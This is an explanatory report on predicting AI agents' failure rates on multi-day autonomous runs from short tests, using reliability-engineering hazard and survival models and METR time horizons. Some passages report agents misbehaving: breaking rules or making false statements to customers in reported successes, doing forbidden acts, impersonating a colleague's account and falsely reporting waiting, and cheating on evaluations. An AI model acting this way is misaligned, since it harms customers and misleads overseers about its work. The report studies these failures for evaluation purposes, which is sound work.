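# Predicting how often AI agents fail on multi-day runs from short tests

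## What is being predicted, and how failure and length are defined

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as editing a file or querying a database, receives the result, and chooses again. Companies now give agents jobs that run for days, but most tests of agents last minutes or hours, so anyone who wants to know how often an agent will fail on a long job has to infer it from short tests. Reliability engineers, who predict how long machines run before they break, have dealt with the same problem for decades. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) applies their terms to agents.

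Suppose a company wants an agent to work alone for 72 hours, moving its billing system to a new database. Nobody has watched this agent work for that long, but the company has results from 300 one-hour test episodes on similar tasks. In 288 of them, all went well. In 3, the agent did not complete the task. In 6, it completed the task only after a person stepped in, and in 3 it passed the test but did something forbidden, such as sending customer records to an outside service. (The figures are invented.) The company wants to predict how likely each of these outcomes is over the 72 hours.

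### Why testers seldom run the full length

The company could in principle run the 72-hour job 300 times and count the failures. That would take 21,600 hours of agent time, which is 900 days on one machine or three days on 300 machines, each with its own working copy of the billing system. Somebody would then have to inspect 300 finished migrations. Running agents around the clock also costs money. Some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

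Even short tests take more calendar time than expected. One evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, takes about 1,000 runs, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The runs should finish in about a day, but the work takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating.

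Long tasks are scarce too. The suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. In March 2026, METR (2026) noted that no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. Writing for METR, one of the original study's main authors called both building the tasks and timing people on them "super expensive". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR has since added much longer tasks, in the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

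Models are also replaced quickly, so a tester who spends months measuring a long-run failure rate may get a good estimate for a model that nobody uses anymore. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). When METR moved to its larger suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available.

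When testers include long tasks, those tasks are the most likely to be missing from the data. In a trial by Khanal and colleagues, the free accounts for three models hit their daily request limit after the short tasks and before the long ones. The missing data inflated the apparent success rate by up to 15%.

### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | In the 72-hour case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step | One cycle in which the agent decides, acts and sees the result | 120 an hour, at two a minute |
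| Episode | One short test of an agent on one task, from start to finish | 300, of one hour each |
| Long run | One continuous piece of autonomous work lasting from many hours to days | 72 hours, or 8,640 steps |
| Hazard rate | The chance of failing in the next unit of length, given no failure so far | 3 in 300, or 1%, in the first hour (task not completed) |
| Survival curve | The probability of having had no failure, plotted against length | 99% at one hour, unknown at 72 |
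| Time horizon | The human working time of tasks that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50% | Not known for this agent; 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, by METR's estimate |

An episode ends when the agent declares that it has finished, or when it reaches a limit on steps or time.

The hazard rate and the survival curve carry the same information. Cut the long run into hours and write h₁ for the hazard rate in the first hour, h₂ for the second, and so on. The probability of getting through n hours without a failure is then

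S(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

This holds exactly, with no assumption about how agents behave. The company needs 72 hazard rates, but its 300 episodes all measure h₁. They contain no direct evidence on later rates such as h₂ or h₄₀, because an agent in its fortieth hour is working with files, notes and mistakes from the previous 39 hours, which an agent in a fresh episode doesn't have. Any forecast for the weekend therefore depends on a claim about the other 71 rates. The textbook claim in reliability engineering, which Khanal and colleagues cite, is that the hazard stays at a constant λ, so survival falls as e^(−λt). Whether this is true of agents has to be tested.

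### Three failures that need separate rates

*The task is not completed.* Most benchmarks count this kind of failure, but the rate depends on whether it covers one run or several. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test on everyday office work, the best agent solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run. On the 94 tasks with three scored runs, it solved 84.0% at least once and 50.0% every time. The single-run figure is the relevant one for a migration that happens once, while the 50.0% is more relevant to a company that wants the same job done every weekend.

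Some incomplete runs have little to do with the agent's decisions. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), language models ran companies in a simulated supply chain, and the software treated a failed call to a model as an order for zero goods. In the first round, 22 of 288 calls to DeepSeek's model failed, as did 8 calls to GPT-6 Luna. Luna's failures came from an account limit of 20 requests a minute and stopped once the test software kept within it. DeepSeek's model still failed seven times in the second round, each time because it used all 12,000 of its allowed tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on hidden reasoning and returned no answer. *MANGO Arena* recommends that evaluators report "the agent never decided" separately. The 72-hour forecast should count both kinds of failure in its total, since either can stop the migration. Reporting them separately is still useful because an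 engineer can fix a request limit before Friday evening.

*A person has to intervene.* Udinmwen reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. A plain pass rate would also count tasks finished with help, which is no use to a company whose staff will be away. A task can be incomplete only once, at the end, but a run can need help many times, so the natural measure is interventions per hour. Six interventions in 300 hours is a rate of 0.02 an hour, and if that rate held, the company should expect 1.4 interventions over the weekend. The rate doesn't measure how much work each intervention takes. The METR author expects that an agent that needs half as many interventions will fail in more complex ways, and that each intervention will take more human labour.

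An intervention can also be the right outcome. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) distinguishes between task completion, policy-compliant completion (every action was also authorised) and safe termination (the agent stops or hands over to a person as its instructions allow). An agent that halts before deleting a live table and asks for permission has failed to work alone, but it has done what the company would want. A single pooled failure rate would count it the same as an agent that deleted the table.

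*A harmful act occurs even though the task passes.* *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found that in 27% to 78% of reported successes on a customer-service benchmark, depending on the model and the setting, the agent had broken a rule or made a false statement to the customer. To catch such cases, an evaluator has to grade each run twice, once on the final state and once on the record of what the agent did and wrote, as *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) does. Harmful acts in failed runs should be counted too. In *CoworkerBench*, the best agent solved 32 tasks on some runs but not on others, and in 16 of those tasks it did something the task forbade during a failed run.

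Harm should have its own rate for another reason, which is that an agent can often recover from a mistake and still complete the task, but it cannot take back a disclosure. Wang and colleagues give the example of a malformed tool call, which is an error but not a failure if the agent corrects it, whereas an unauthorised disclosure is a safety failure regardless of the final answer. In the company's data, incomplete tasks and forbidden acts both occur at a rate of 1% an hour. The company can probably accept that rate of incomplete tasks for the migration, which it could restart on Monday, but it could hardly accept the same rate for leaks of customer records.

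### Five measures of length

A run's length can be measured in clock hours, human working time, steps, tokens or changes made to outside systems, and these measures differ widely.

Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company. The agent was supposed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. Instead it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run is fairly long measured in steps (98 actions) but short measured in time (22 minutes). It made two changes to outside systems, the renamed account and the misdirected message, and these account for nearly all the damage.

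Tasks that take people the same amount of time can also require different numbers of steps from an agent. Khanal and colleagues found that document-processing tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks that take people just as long need 15 to 25. If each call carried the same risk, the software tasks would expose the agent to about three times as much risk, but a chart that measures length in human minutes would show both kinds of task as equally long.

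An agent can run for a long time while taking hardly any steps. *ReLiveGym* (2026), one of the rare tests that last for weeks, replays real events to agents that can choose when to wake up. One agent worked normally for the first week, slept for three weeks, then tried to deliver all its outstanding work on the final day. Measured by clock time, the run lasted a month, though the agent was inactive for most of it. Ranking runs by tokens gives yet another order. Wang and colleagues cite a simulated vending business in which runs exceed 20 million tokens, although each decision is simple.

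The best measure of length is probably the one that the failure increases with. Wrong decisions should accumulate with the number of steps, and problems from an overfull memory should increase with the number of tokens. Passwords expire and prices change with clock time, whatever the agent is doing. Harm to others can increase only with the changes an agent makes outside its own workspace. A forecast for the weekend may therefore measure length in steps to predict incomplete tasks and in outside changes to predict harm. Testers should log all five measures for every episode, since nobody can reconstruct them afterwards.

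### What a time horizon does and does not mean

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the most widely quoted length measure. METR derives it from a curve of agents' success against the time the tasks take humans. METR explains in its list of common questions that the horizon measures task difficulty and not, as the name might suggest, how long an agent can act on its own.

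The difference is large because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At four times human speed (an illustrative figure), 72 hours of uninterrupted agent work would equal 288 hours of human work, or about seven 40-hour weeks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the newest horizon is about one human working week, for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the same speed, an agent would finish that work in ten hours, so a one-week horizon at a 50% success rate may cover only about a seventh of the 72-hour job.

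METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The distinction matters to the company because its database migration is connected work, and a wrong choice of format on Friday night can spoil everything the agent builds on it. If the weekend's work were instead 72 unrelated one-hour jobs, and the agent began each one afresh, the company's 300 episodes would be close to direct evidence.

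Several other limits apply:

- Human time is an uneven scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 human minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.
- The estimates are rough at the long end. Cotra gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the suite it then had.
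- A horizon belongs to a type of work. The METR author puts horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times below those for software. On real research work inside OpenAI and Google the gap to the benchmark also looks wide: Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that extrapolated METR horizons at 80% success were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the METR side from a general capability index, so the ratios are loose, but an error in the index would have to be enormous to close gaps of that size.
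- Fifty per cent is a low bar. A horizon of X hours does not mean that one can hand over tasks shorter than X, the METR author warns, since some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more.

### Required and realised length

Measuring a task's length by what the agent did can mislead, because failed attempts add steps. The required length is the number of steps in a sound solution, and the realised length is the number the agent took. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. If that happened all weekend, the company's 72-hour run would make only 18 hours' worth of progress.

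Realised length therefore partly reflects failure, and it is a poor predictor of it. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared three coding agents on two sets of real software bugs and found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, but when different agents were compared on the same task, the successful runs were longer. Hard tasks both lengthen runs and make failure more likely, which is enough to produce the first pattern even if length does not itself cause failure. The second pattern fits the paper's finding that agents that read more before editing and test more afterwards succeed more often, since both take extra steps. Evaluators should therefore plot failures against a length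 known before the run begins, such as the required number of steps or the human working time.

Once the company has defined failure and length, it can start forecasting with the simplest model, which compounds the per-step error rate, and then fit a curve to success rates at different task lengths. Next it checks whether a few hard tasks account for the failures, whether one error makes the next more likely, and what could go wrong only after many hours. It adjusts for retries, checkers and parallel agents, and compares its methods with those of people who operate robots and self-driving cars. Finally, it decides how many episodes are enough, tests the forecast on some longer runs, and estimates how much of it will apply to the next AI model.

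## Multiplying out the per-step error rate

The simplest forecast treats a long run as a chain in which every step has to go right. Let p be the probability that the agent gets a given step right. If one step's outcome has no influence on the next, the agent gets two steps right with probability p × p, three with probability p³, and N with probability

S(N) = p^N.

This is the compounding-error model. It sets every hazard rate in the survival formula to the same value, 1 − p. Taking logarithms gives the inverse, which is the number of steps the agent can complete with a chosen probability s:

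N = ln(s) / ln(p).

When the per-step error rate (1 − p) is small, ln(p) is very close to −(1 − p), so the length at 50% success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a short proof that this estimate is slightly too high, because ln(p) is always a little below −(1 − p).

| Chance that a step is right (p) | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 50% success | Success over the 8,640 steps of a 72-hour run |
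| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 10 | 69 | Practically zero |
| 0.999 | 105 | 693 | 0.02% |
| 0.9999 | 1,054 | 6,931 | 42% |

The company with the database migration can apply the model to hours instead of steps. Its agent failed to complete the task in 1% of one-hour episodes, so the forecast chance of success over 72 hours is 0.99^72, or about 48%. The forecast is the same when calculated by step. At 120 steps an hour, a 1% hourly failure rate equals one fatal error in about 11,900 steps, and the full run takes 8,640 steps.

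The answer is very different if the company counts wrong steps in the logs instead. Suppose one step in a hundred is wrong because the agent mistypes a command or opens the wrong file. The model then predicts success in only 30% of one-hour episodes, but the agent completed the task in 99% of them, so nearly all of those errors must have been harmless or repaired. Counting failed episodes avoids this problem, but it misses bad choices that would wreck the migration in hour 30 without causing a failure in a one-hour episode.

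### The three assumptions

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, notes that the formula assumes errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, and that the agent never recovers from an error.

When errors cluster, long runs succeed more often than p^N predicts, as long as success means a run with no errors. Suppose a run has two steps, each with a 10% chance of error. Both steps go right 81% of the time if the errors are independent, but 90% of the time if they always occur together, because the same number of errors falls in fewer runs. The probability that both steps go right is (1 − ε)² plus the covariance of the two errors, where ε is the error rate. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) extends this to longer runs by using each step's chance of success given that every earlier step succeeded. If steps are positively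 correlated, so that this chance is higher than the step's average success rate, multiplying the averages understates reliability.

Khanal and colleagues claim the opposite in an appendix, where they derive a bound under which correlated errors make success fall faster than exponentially. The bound fails for a task with two steps. If each step has a 10% error rate and the errors always coincide, the bound puts success at 75% at most, but the true rate is 90%.

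The assumption of a constant rate also fails because the error rate on the same steps can depend on the length of the whole task. In four preregistered experiments with two open-weight reasoning models, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, set the same task at two lengths and compared accuracy on the opening steps that both versions shared. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version every time. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists in the longer task's prompt. A value of p from a short test can therefore be too high even for the first minutes of a long run. The value of p also depends on the software around the language model. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, note that the same model completes longer tasks when engineers improve that software.

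Recovery makes the largest difference. Miranda's alternative is a process with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of getting back. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off, a 50% chance of returning at each step. It will be on track about 98% of the time, however long the run. An agent with the same error rate but no way back has a 37% chance of still being on track after 100 steps, and a 0.004% chance after 1,000. The version with no way back better describes harmful acts such as leaking customer records.

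### LeCun's argument and the replies

Yann LeCun, then at Meta and New York University, made the formula famous as an argument against the basic design of language models. These models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n. He called this "not fixable (without a major redesign)" on his slide. Miranda calculated that a 1% error rate per token would make half of all answers wrong within about 70 tokens, and a 0.1% rate within about 700.

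The argument assumes that errors are independent, which LeCun himself calls "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He has kept the conclusion, though, and Brown University (2026) reported in April that he sees the language-model approach as essentially a dead end.

One reply is that models can correct themselves. In an online discussion, *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, a commenter pointed out that a model reasoning in text can write down a wrong estimate, then revise it and reach the right answer. The probability of error rises and then falls, which the formula doesn't allow. Another participant defended a weaker version of LeCun's view, arguing that a model trained to imitate human text will sometimes make mistakes that no human made, and has no examples of recovering from them. On this view, models should recover well in writing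 where people correct themselves publicly, such as forum posts, and badly in scientific papers, where readers see only the finished product. The same participant later wrote that they had become less convinced that language models are doomed.

The reply that models can recover from their mistakes is stronger for agents than for plain text, because agents get feedback from their environment. A failed test or an error message exposes a mistake even if the training data contained none like it. Recovery still doesn't help with mistakes that produce no error message, such as a date format that the new database accepts but misreads.

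The other reply is that most steps hardly matter. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide the n tokens of an answer into k "key" tokens, which depend on distant context or settle a fact, and the rest, which grammar and the surrounding text largely determine. The chance of a correct answer becomes

(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k),

where e_key and e_non are the two error rates and e_non is close to zero. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text are key. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, 90 key tokens with a 1% error rate each would give a 40% chance of success. Applying the 1% to all 1,000 tokens would give 0.004%.

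But if key tokens remain a fixed share of the text, the decay is still exponential, though about eleven times slower. Arbuzov and colleagues get a gentler curve only by assuming that k grows more slowly than n. If k grows with the logarithm of n, success falls as a power of n, and if k stops growing, success levels off. They present this assumption as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark.

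The same idea applies to an agent's steps. If only 50 of the 8,640 steps in the migration are decisions that could make it fail, and the agent gets each right 99% of the time, the migration succeeds 61% of the time. It is hard to know how the number of such decisions grows between a one-hour job and a 72-hour one. The number could grow in proportion to the job's length, or the agent could make most of these decisions on Friday evening and spend the rest of the weekend carrying them out.

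### Small gains in p, large gains in length

The inverse formula can also support optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, make the same assumptions as LeCun and point out that the task length N rises very steeply as p approaches 1. Halving the error rate roughly doubles N. An agent that improves from 99% to 99.5% per step, then to 99.75%, gains less accuracy the second time, but N roughly doubles both times. Time horizons can therefore keep rising exponentially at a steady rate while gains on short tests shrink.

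A short test can reveal little about how a model will perform on a longer run. One experiment gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without intermediate reasoning. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce this result, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect first turn. Accuracy fell as the run went on, partly because of self-conditioning, the tendency to make more errors once the context contains some.

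Models that reasoned before answering did far better. When the researchers asked for many additions in a single turn, GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. If the compounding-error model held, GPT-5's per-step error rate would be about a fifth of Claude 4 Sonnet's. Both rates would be well under 1%, too low to distinguish with a test of a few dozen steps.

The same steepness makes forecasts sensitive to small mistakes in the estimated error rate. Over 8,640 steps, an error rate of 0.01% gives a 42% chance of success, while 0.02% gives 18%.

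### Testing the formula on synthetic tasks

The cleanest way to test p^N is to make an agent repeat one kind of step and increase the number of repetitions. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models this way, most of them already old, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. The models did four artificial tasks: tracking account balances through a series of transactions, following a variable through reassignments, applying edits to a string in order, and following a hidden chain of nodes by calling a tool that reveals one link at a time. A simulator checked every answer exactly. The study analysed 10,664 runs of 2 to 32 steps.

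Mittal fitted three curves to the results for each of the 36 combinations of model and task: geometric decay, a straight line, and a threshold beyond which success collapses. Geometric decay fitted best in 28 of them. This supports geometric decay, but the two alternatives were weak. A curve with a slowly rising or falling hazard rate would have been a stronger alternative, but Mittal did not test one.

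Judged by eye, compounding fits worst on the hidden-chain task, the only one in which the agent has to work out the path itself. Qwen2.5-72B solved every chain of two or four links and 87% of those with eight. Compounding would predict about 76% at sixteen links, but the model solved only 13%. Testing only up to four links would have given an estimate of 100% for p and a forecast of success at any length.

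Accuracy also fell within the longer runs, from an average of 58% of steps right in the first third to 44% in the last third. Mittal takes this as a rising hazard rate, which would make p^N too optimistic. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because Mittal also finds that agents seldom recover from a first error. If a wrong balance carries forward and makes later steps wrong, average accuracy will fall through the run even when the chance of a first error stays constant. Measuring the hazard rate requires counting only first errors at each step, as a share of the runs that had no earlier error.

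A run's length can be measured in steps or tokens. Mittal also ran the same operations with the full history, with a shortened history, and with all the operations in a single prompt. Success fell fastest with the shortened history and at about the same rate in the other two conditions, so the number of steps mattered more than the number of tokens on these tasks. But shortening the history also removed the agent's earlier work, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of context length.

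Mittal's projections to real work need more caution. From an average per-step reliability of 0.61, the paper projects 42% success at 8 steps, 30% at 30 and 24% at 100. But 0.61^8 is about 2%, and 0.61^100 is effectively zero. The published figures make sense only if success rates were calculated separately for models and tasks of unequal reliability, then averaged. Suppose one agent gets 99% of steps right and another gets 23%, for an average of 61%. At 8 steps they succeed 92% and 0% of the time, which averages to 46%. At 100 steps the average is 18%, all of it from the better agent. A figure like Mittal's 24% therefore doesn't describe any particular agent, so a company about to deploy one agent can't use it.

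*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) gives the formula somewhat better support. It tested five models without tools on reasoning chains of increasing depth, with 40 trials at each point. In two of three kinds of reasoning, the leading models followed geometric decay, keeping between 92% and 99% of their accuracy with each step. At those rates, they would keep between 2% and 61% of it over 50 steps. The formula seems to work best when the steps are alike and the model gets no outside feedback that could help it catch a mistake, conditions that a weekend of database work doesn't meet.

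### Testing it on realistic tasks

Khanal and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on more realistic work. They ran the models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, three times each with two kinds of control software, for 23,392 episodes in all. They sorted the tasks by estimated human time. With the standard control software, average success was 76.3% on short tasks (up to 5 minutes), 59.8% on medium tasks (5 to 30 minutes), 50.5% on long tasks (30 to 120 minutes) and 52.1% on very long tasks (120 minutes or more).

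They conclude that reliability falls faster than geometrically. Their main example is Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. Counting a long task as about four short ones, they predict that it will succeed on 0.758⁴, or 33%, of long tasks, and it succeeded on 22.2%. By the same calculation, GLM-4.5 Air also falls below its prediction, but the other eight models exceed theirs. Mistral 24B, for example, succeeded on 63% of long tasks against a predicted 30%.

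Khanal and colleagues attribute the supposed excess to persistent errors, since an agent that forms a wrong hypothesis tends to stick with it. They cite a rise in the share of GLM-4.5 Air's episodes that ended before the agent had completed the first subtask, from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. But errors have little time to accumulate that early, so it seems more likely that the long tasks were harder from the first step, or that a longer assignment made the opening steps less accurate, as in Zhao's experiments.

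Khanal and colleagues also propose a measure of "meltdown", the point at which an agent stops making coherent progress and begins to loop, contradict itself or invent tool results. If agents melt down suddenly, their error rate per step isn't constant, and short tests might end before the change. The measure uses the entropy of the last five tool calls, which is zero when all five use the same tool and about 2.3 bits when all five use different ones. It records a meltdown when entropy passes 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier. By this measure, the two models with the best scores on very long tasks melted down most often: DeepSeek V3 in 19% of very long episodes and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, against at most 4% for the others. The researchers call this a paradox and suggest that stronger models try more ambitious strategies.

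The explanation may simply be varied tool use. With five calls, entropy passes 1.711 bits whenever the agent uses at least four different tools. A competent programmer would exceed that threshold by listing a directory, reading a file, editing it, running the tests and reading the file again. An agent stuck calling one tool repeatedly would have an entropy of zero. Khanal and colleagues planned to check the thresholds against hand-labelled episodes, but left that for future work and set the thresholds from short episodes instead. Until someone does that check, the measure is better read as a count of varied tool use than as a failure rate.

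### The choice of clock

The claim of faster-than-geometric decay depends on the multiple of four. That number roughly matches step counts in programming, where one of the long examples takes 15 to 25 steps and a short one takes 4 to 6. But human minutes define the buckets, and by that measure a long task is at least 6 times as long as a short one, and a very long task at least 24 times as long. Human minutes are a common choice. According to Zhao, Ord fitted a constant hazard per human minute to METR's data, which gives each agent a half-life.

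The table shows short-task success raised to the power of each multiple, calculated in two ways. The first uses the ten models' average success rate of 76.3%. The second raises each model's own rate to that power, then averages the results. The row for agent steps uses the study's estimate of up to 60 steps for a very long task, compared with about 5 for a short programming task.

| Tasks and clock | Multiple of a short task | Predicted from the average rate | Predicted model by model | Observed |
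| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long, the study's multiple | 4 | 34% | 46% | 50.5% |
| Long, human minutes | At least 6 | At most 20% | At most 36% | 50.5% |
| Very long, agent steps | About 12 | 4% | 21% | 52.1% |
| Very long, human minutes | At least 24 | At most 0.15% | At most 9% | 52.1% |

When task length is measured in human minutes, the compounding-error model predicts 0.15% success on very long tasks, where Khanal and colleagues observed 52%. Much of that gap comes from averaging over unequal AI models, but calculating separately for each one still gives no more than 9%. The same data refute the compounding-error model in opposite directions, since agents fail sooner than it predicts with Qwen3 30B and a multiple of four, but last far longer than it predicts with all ten AI models and task length in human minutes.

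Step count is probably the fairer measure of task length, since it helps to explain why the three kinds of work behaved so differently. The long document task that Khanal and colleagues describe needs at most about twice as many tool calls as a short one, and partial-credit scores for document work barely fell, from 0.74 on short tasks to 0.71 on very long ones. In programming, where the number of steps grows much more, scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44. However, average success rose slightly between the long and very long tasks, and for Llama 3.3 70B it rose from 37% to 55%. A constant error rate can't explain that rise under any measure that ranks the very long tasks as longer, so the two groups of tasks must differ in more than length.

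The company's forecast of 48% also depends on an assumption about how risk grows with the length of a run, which 300 episodes of equal length cannot check. To test it, the company would have to run the same kind of migration work at several lengths, perhaps 15 minutes, one hour and four hours, and count the steps at each length.

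## Fitting a curve of success against task length

An evaluator can plot an agent's success rate on tasks of several lengths, fit a curve to the points, and use it to estimate the success rate at a length nobody has tested. METR's time horizon comes from a curve of this kind, and the main alternative curves are also fitted to METR's data.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, it used more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. On the longer tasks, these were by professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) It estimates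 the length of tasks that have no usable human time, which make up 29% of its 228-task suite.

METR then runs each agent on each task several times and marks every run as a pass or a fail. The original study used eight runs per task, and METR now uses six, according to its own description. Some tasks produce a continuous score, which METR counts as a pass if it reaches a threshold based on human performance and as a fail otherwise, even if the agent gets most of the way there. For a group of eight-hour machine-learning tasks, the threshold is the average score of people who worked on them for seven to nine hours.

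The last step is a logistic regression, a standard way to fit an S-shaped curve to pass-or-fail results. The chance of success on a task of human length t is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

and METR estimates h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h the formula gives 50%, so h is the time horizon. β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) are (h/t)^β, so if β is 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds. The horizon at any other success rate p is

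T_p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR found a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a β of about 1.

METR picks the values of h and β that make the observed results most probable, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. To get a confidence interval, it repeatedly resamples the families, tasks and runs, refitting the curve each time. With the older, smaller suite, METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

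That interval leaves out errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR also ignores failed attempts, because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. This makes tasks look shorter, since a person who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six to finish. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

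The two parameters also cannot fit short and long tasks separately. The formula predicts almost certain success on tasks far shorter than h, so a few careless failures on easy tasks make the whole curve shallower. This raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR demonstrated the effect by editing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The edit only turned failures into passes, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

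### A constant hazard rate

Toby Ord of Oxford University proposed a simpler curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀).

This is the compounding-error model with human minutes in place of steps. T₅₀, the 50% horizon, becomes a half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The subtasks can differ in length. An hour of work carries the same risk whether it consists of six 10-minute pieces or one 20-minute piece and forty 1-minute pieces.

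The half-life determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon is about a third of the half-life, the 90% horizon a seventh, and the 99% horizon a seventieth, and each additional nine of reliability divides the length by ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% horizon was 0.25 times its 50% horizon, compared with a predicted 0.32, and Ord considered the difference to be within the margin of error. He also drew exponential curves over METR's plots for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well overall as METR's curves, with one parameter instead of two, but he did not run a formal comparison.

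People already looked different from agents, succeeding on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. A constant hazard predicts only 0.4% at 12 hours, because the success rate is squared each time the task length doubles. Ord halved the rate instead and got 6.25%, which understates the gap between the model and the human results. He suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that the human curve combines people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

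### A falling hazard rate

In February 2026 Ord changed his mind about agents too. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credited an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the standard next step in complexity:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^κ).

The hazard rate is now proportional to t^(κ−1). If κ is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's earlier one. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls as tasks get longer. At κ = 0.6, for example, the hazard at ten hours is 40% of the hazard at one hour.

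Hamilton's estimate of κ was below 1 for every AI model. Ord describes the estimates as clustered around 0.6, although those for leading models range from about 0.6 to 0.9. The estimate for humans was about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Newer models had longer horizons because their hazard was lower at every task length, while κ hardly changed.

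A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it contains, so a better fit alone would not have persuaded Ord. He was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. But these results are not independent, because all the models attempted the same tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR found that agents tended to do better or worse than task length would predict on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.40. An unrepresentative set of tasks would therefore push all the κ estimates in the same direction.

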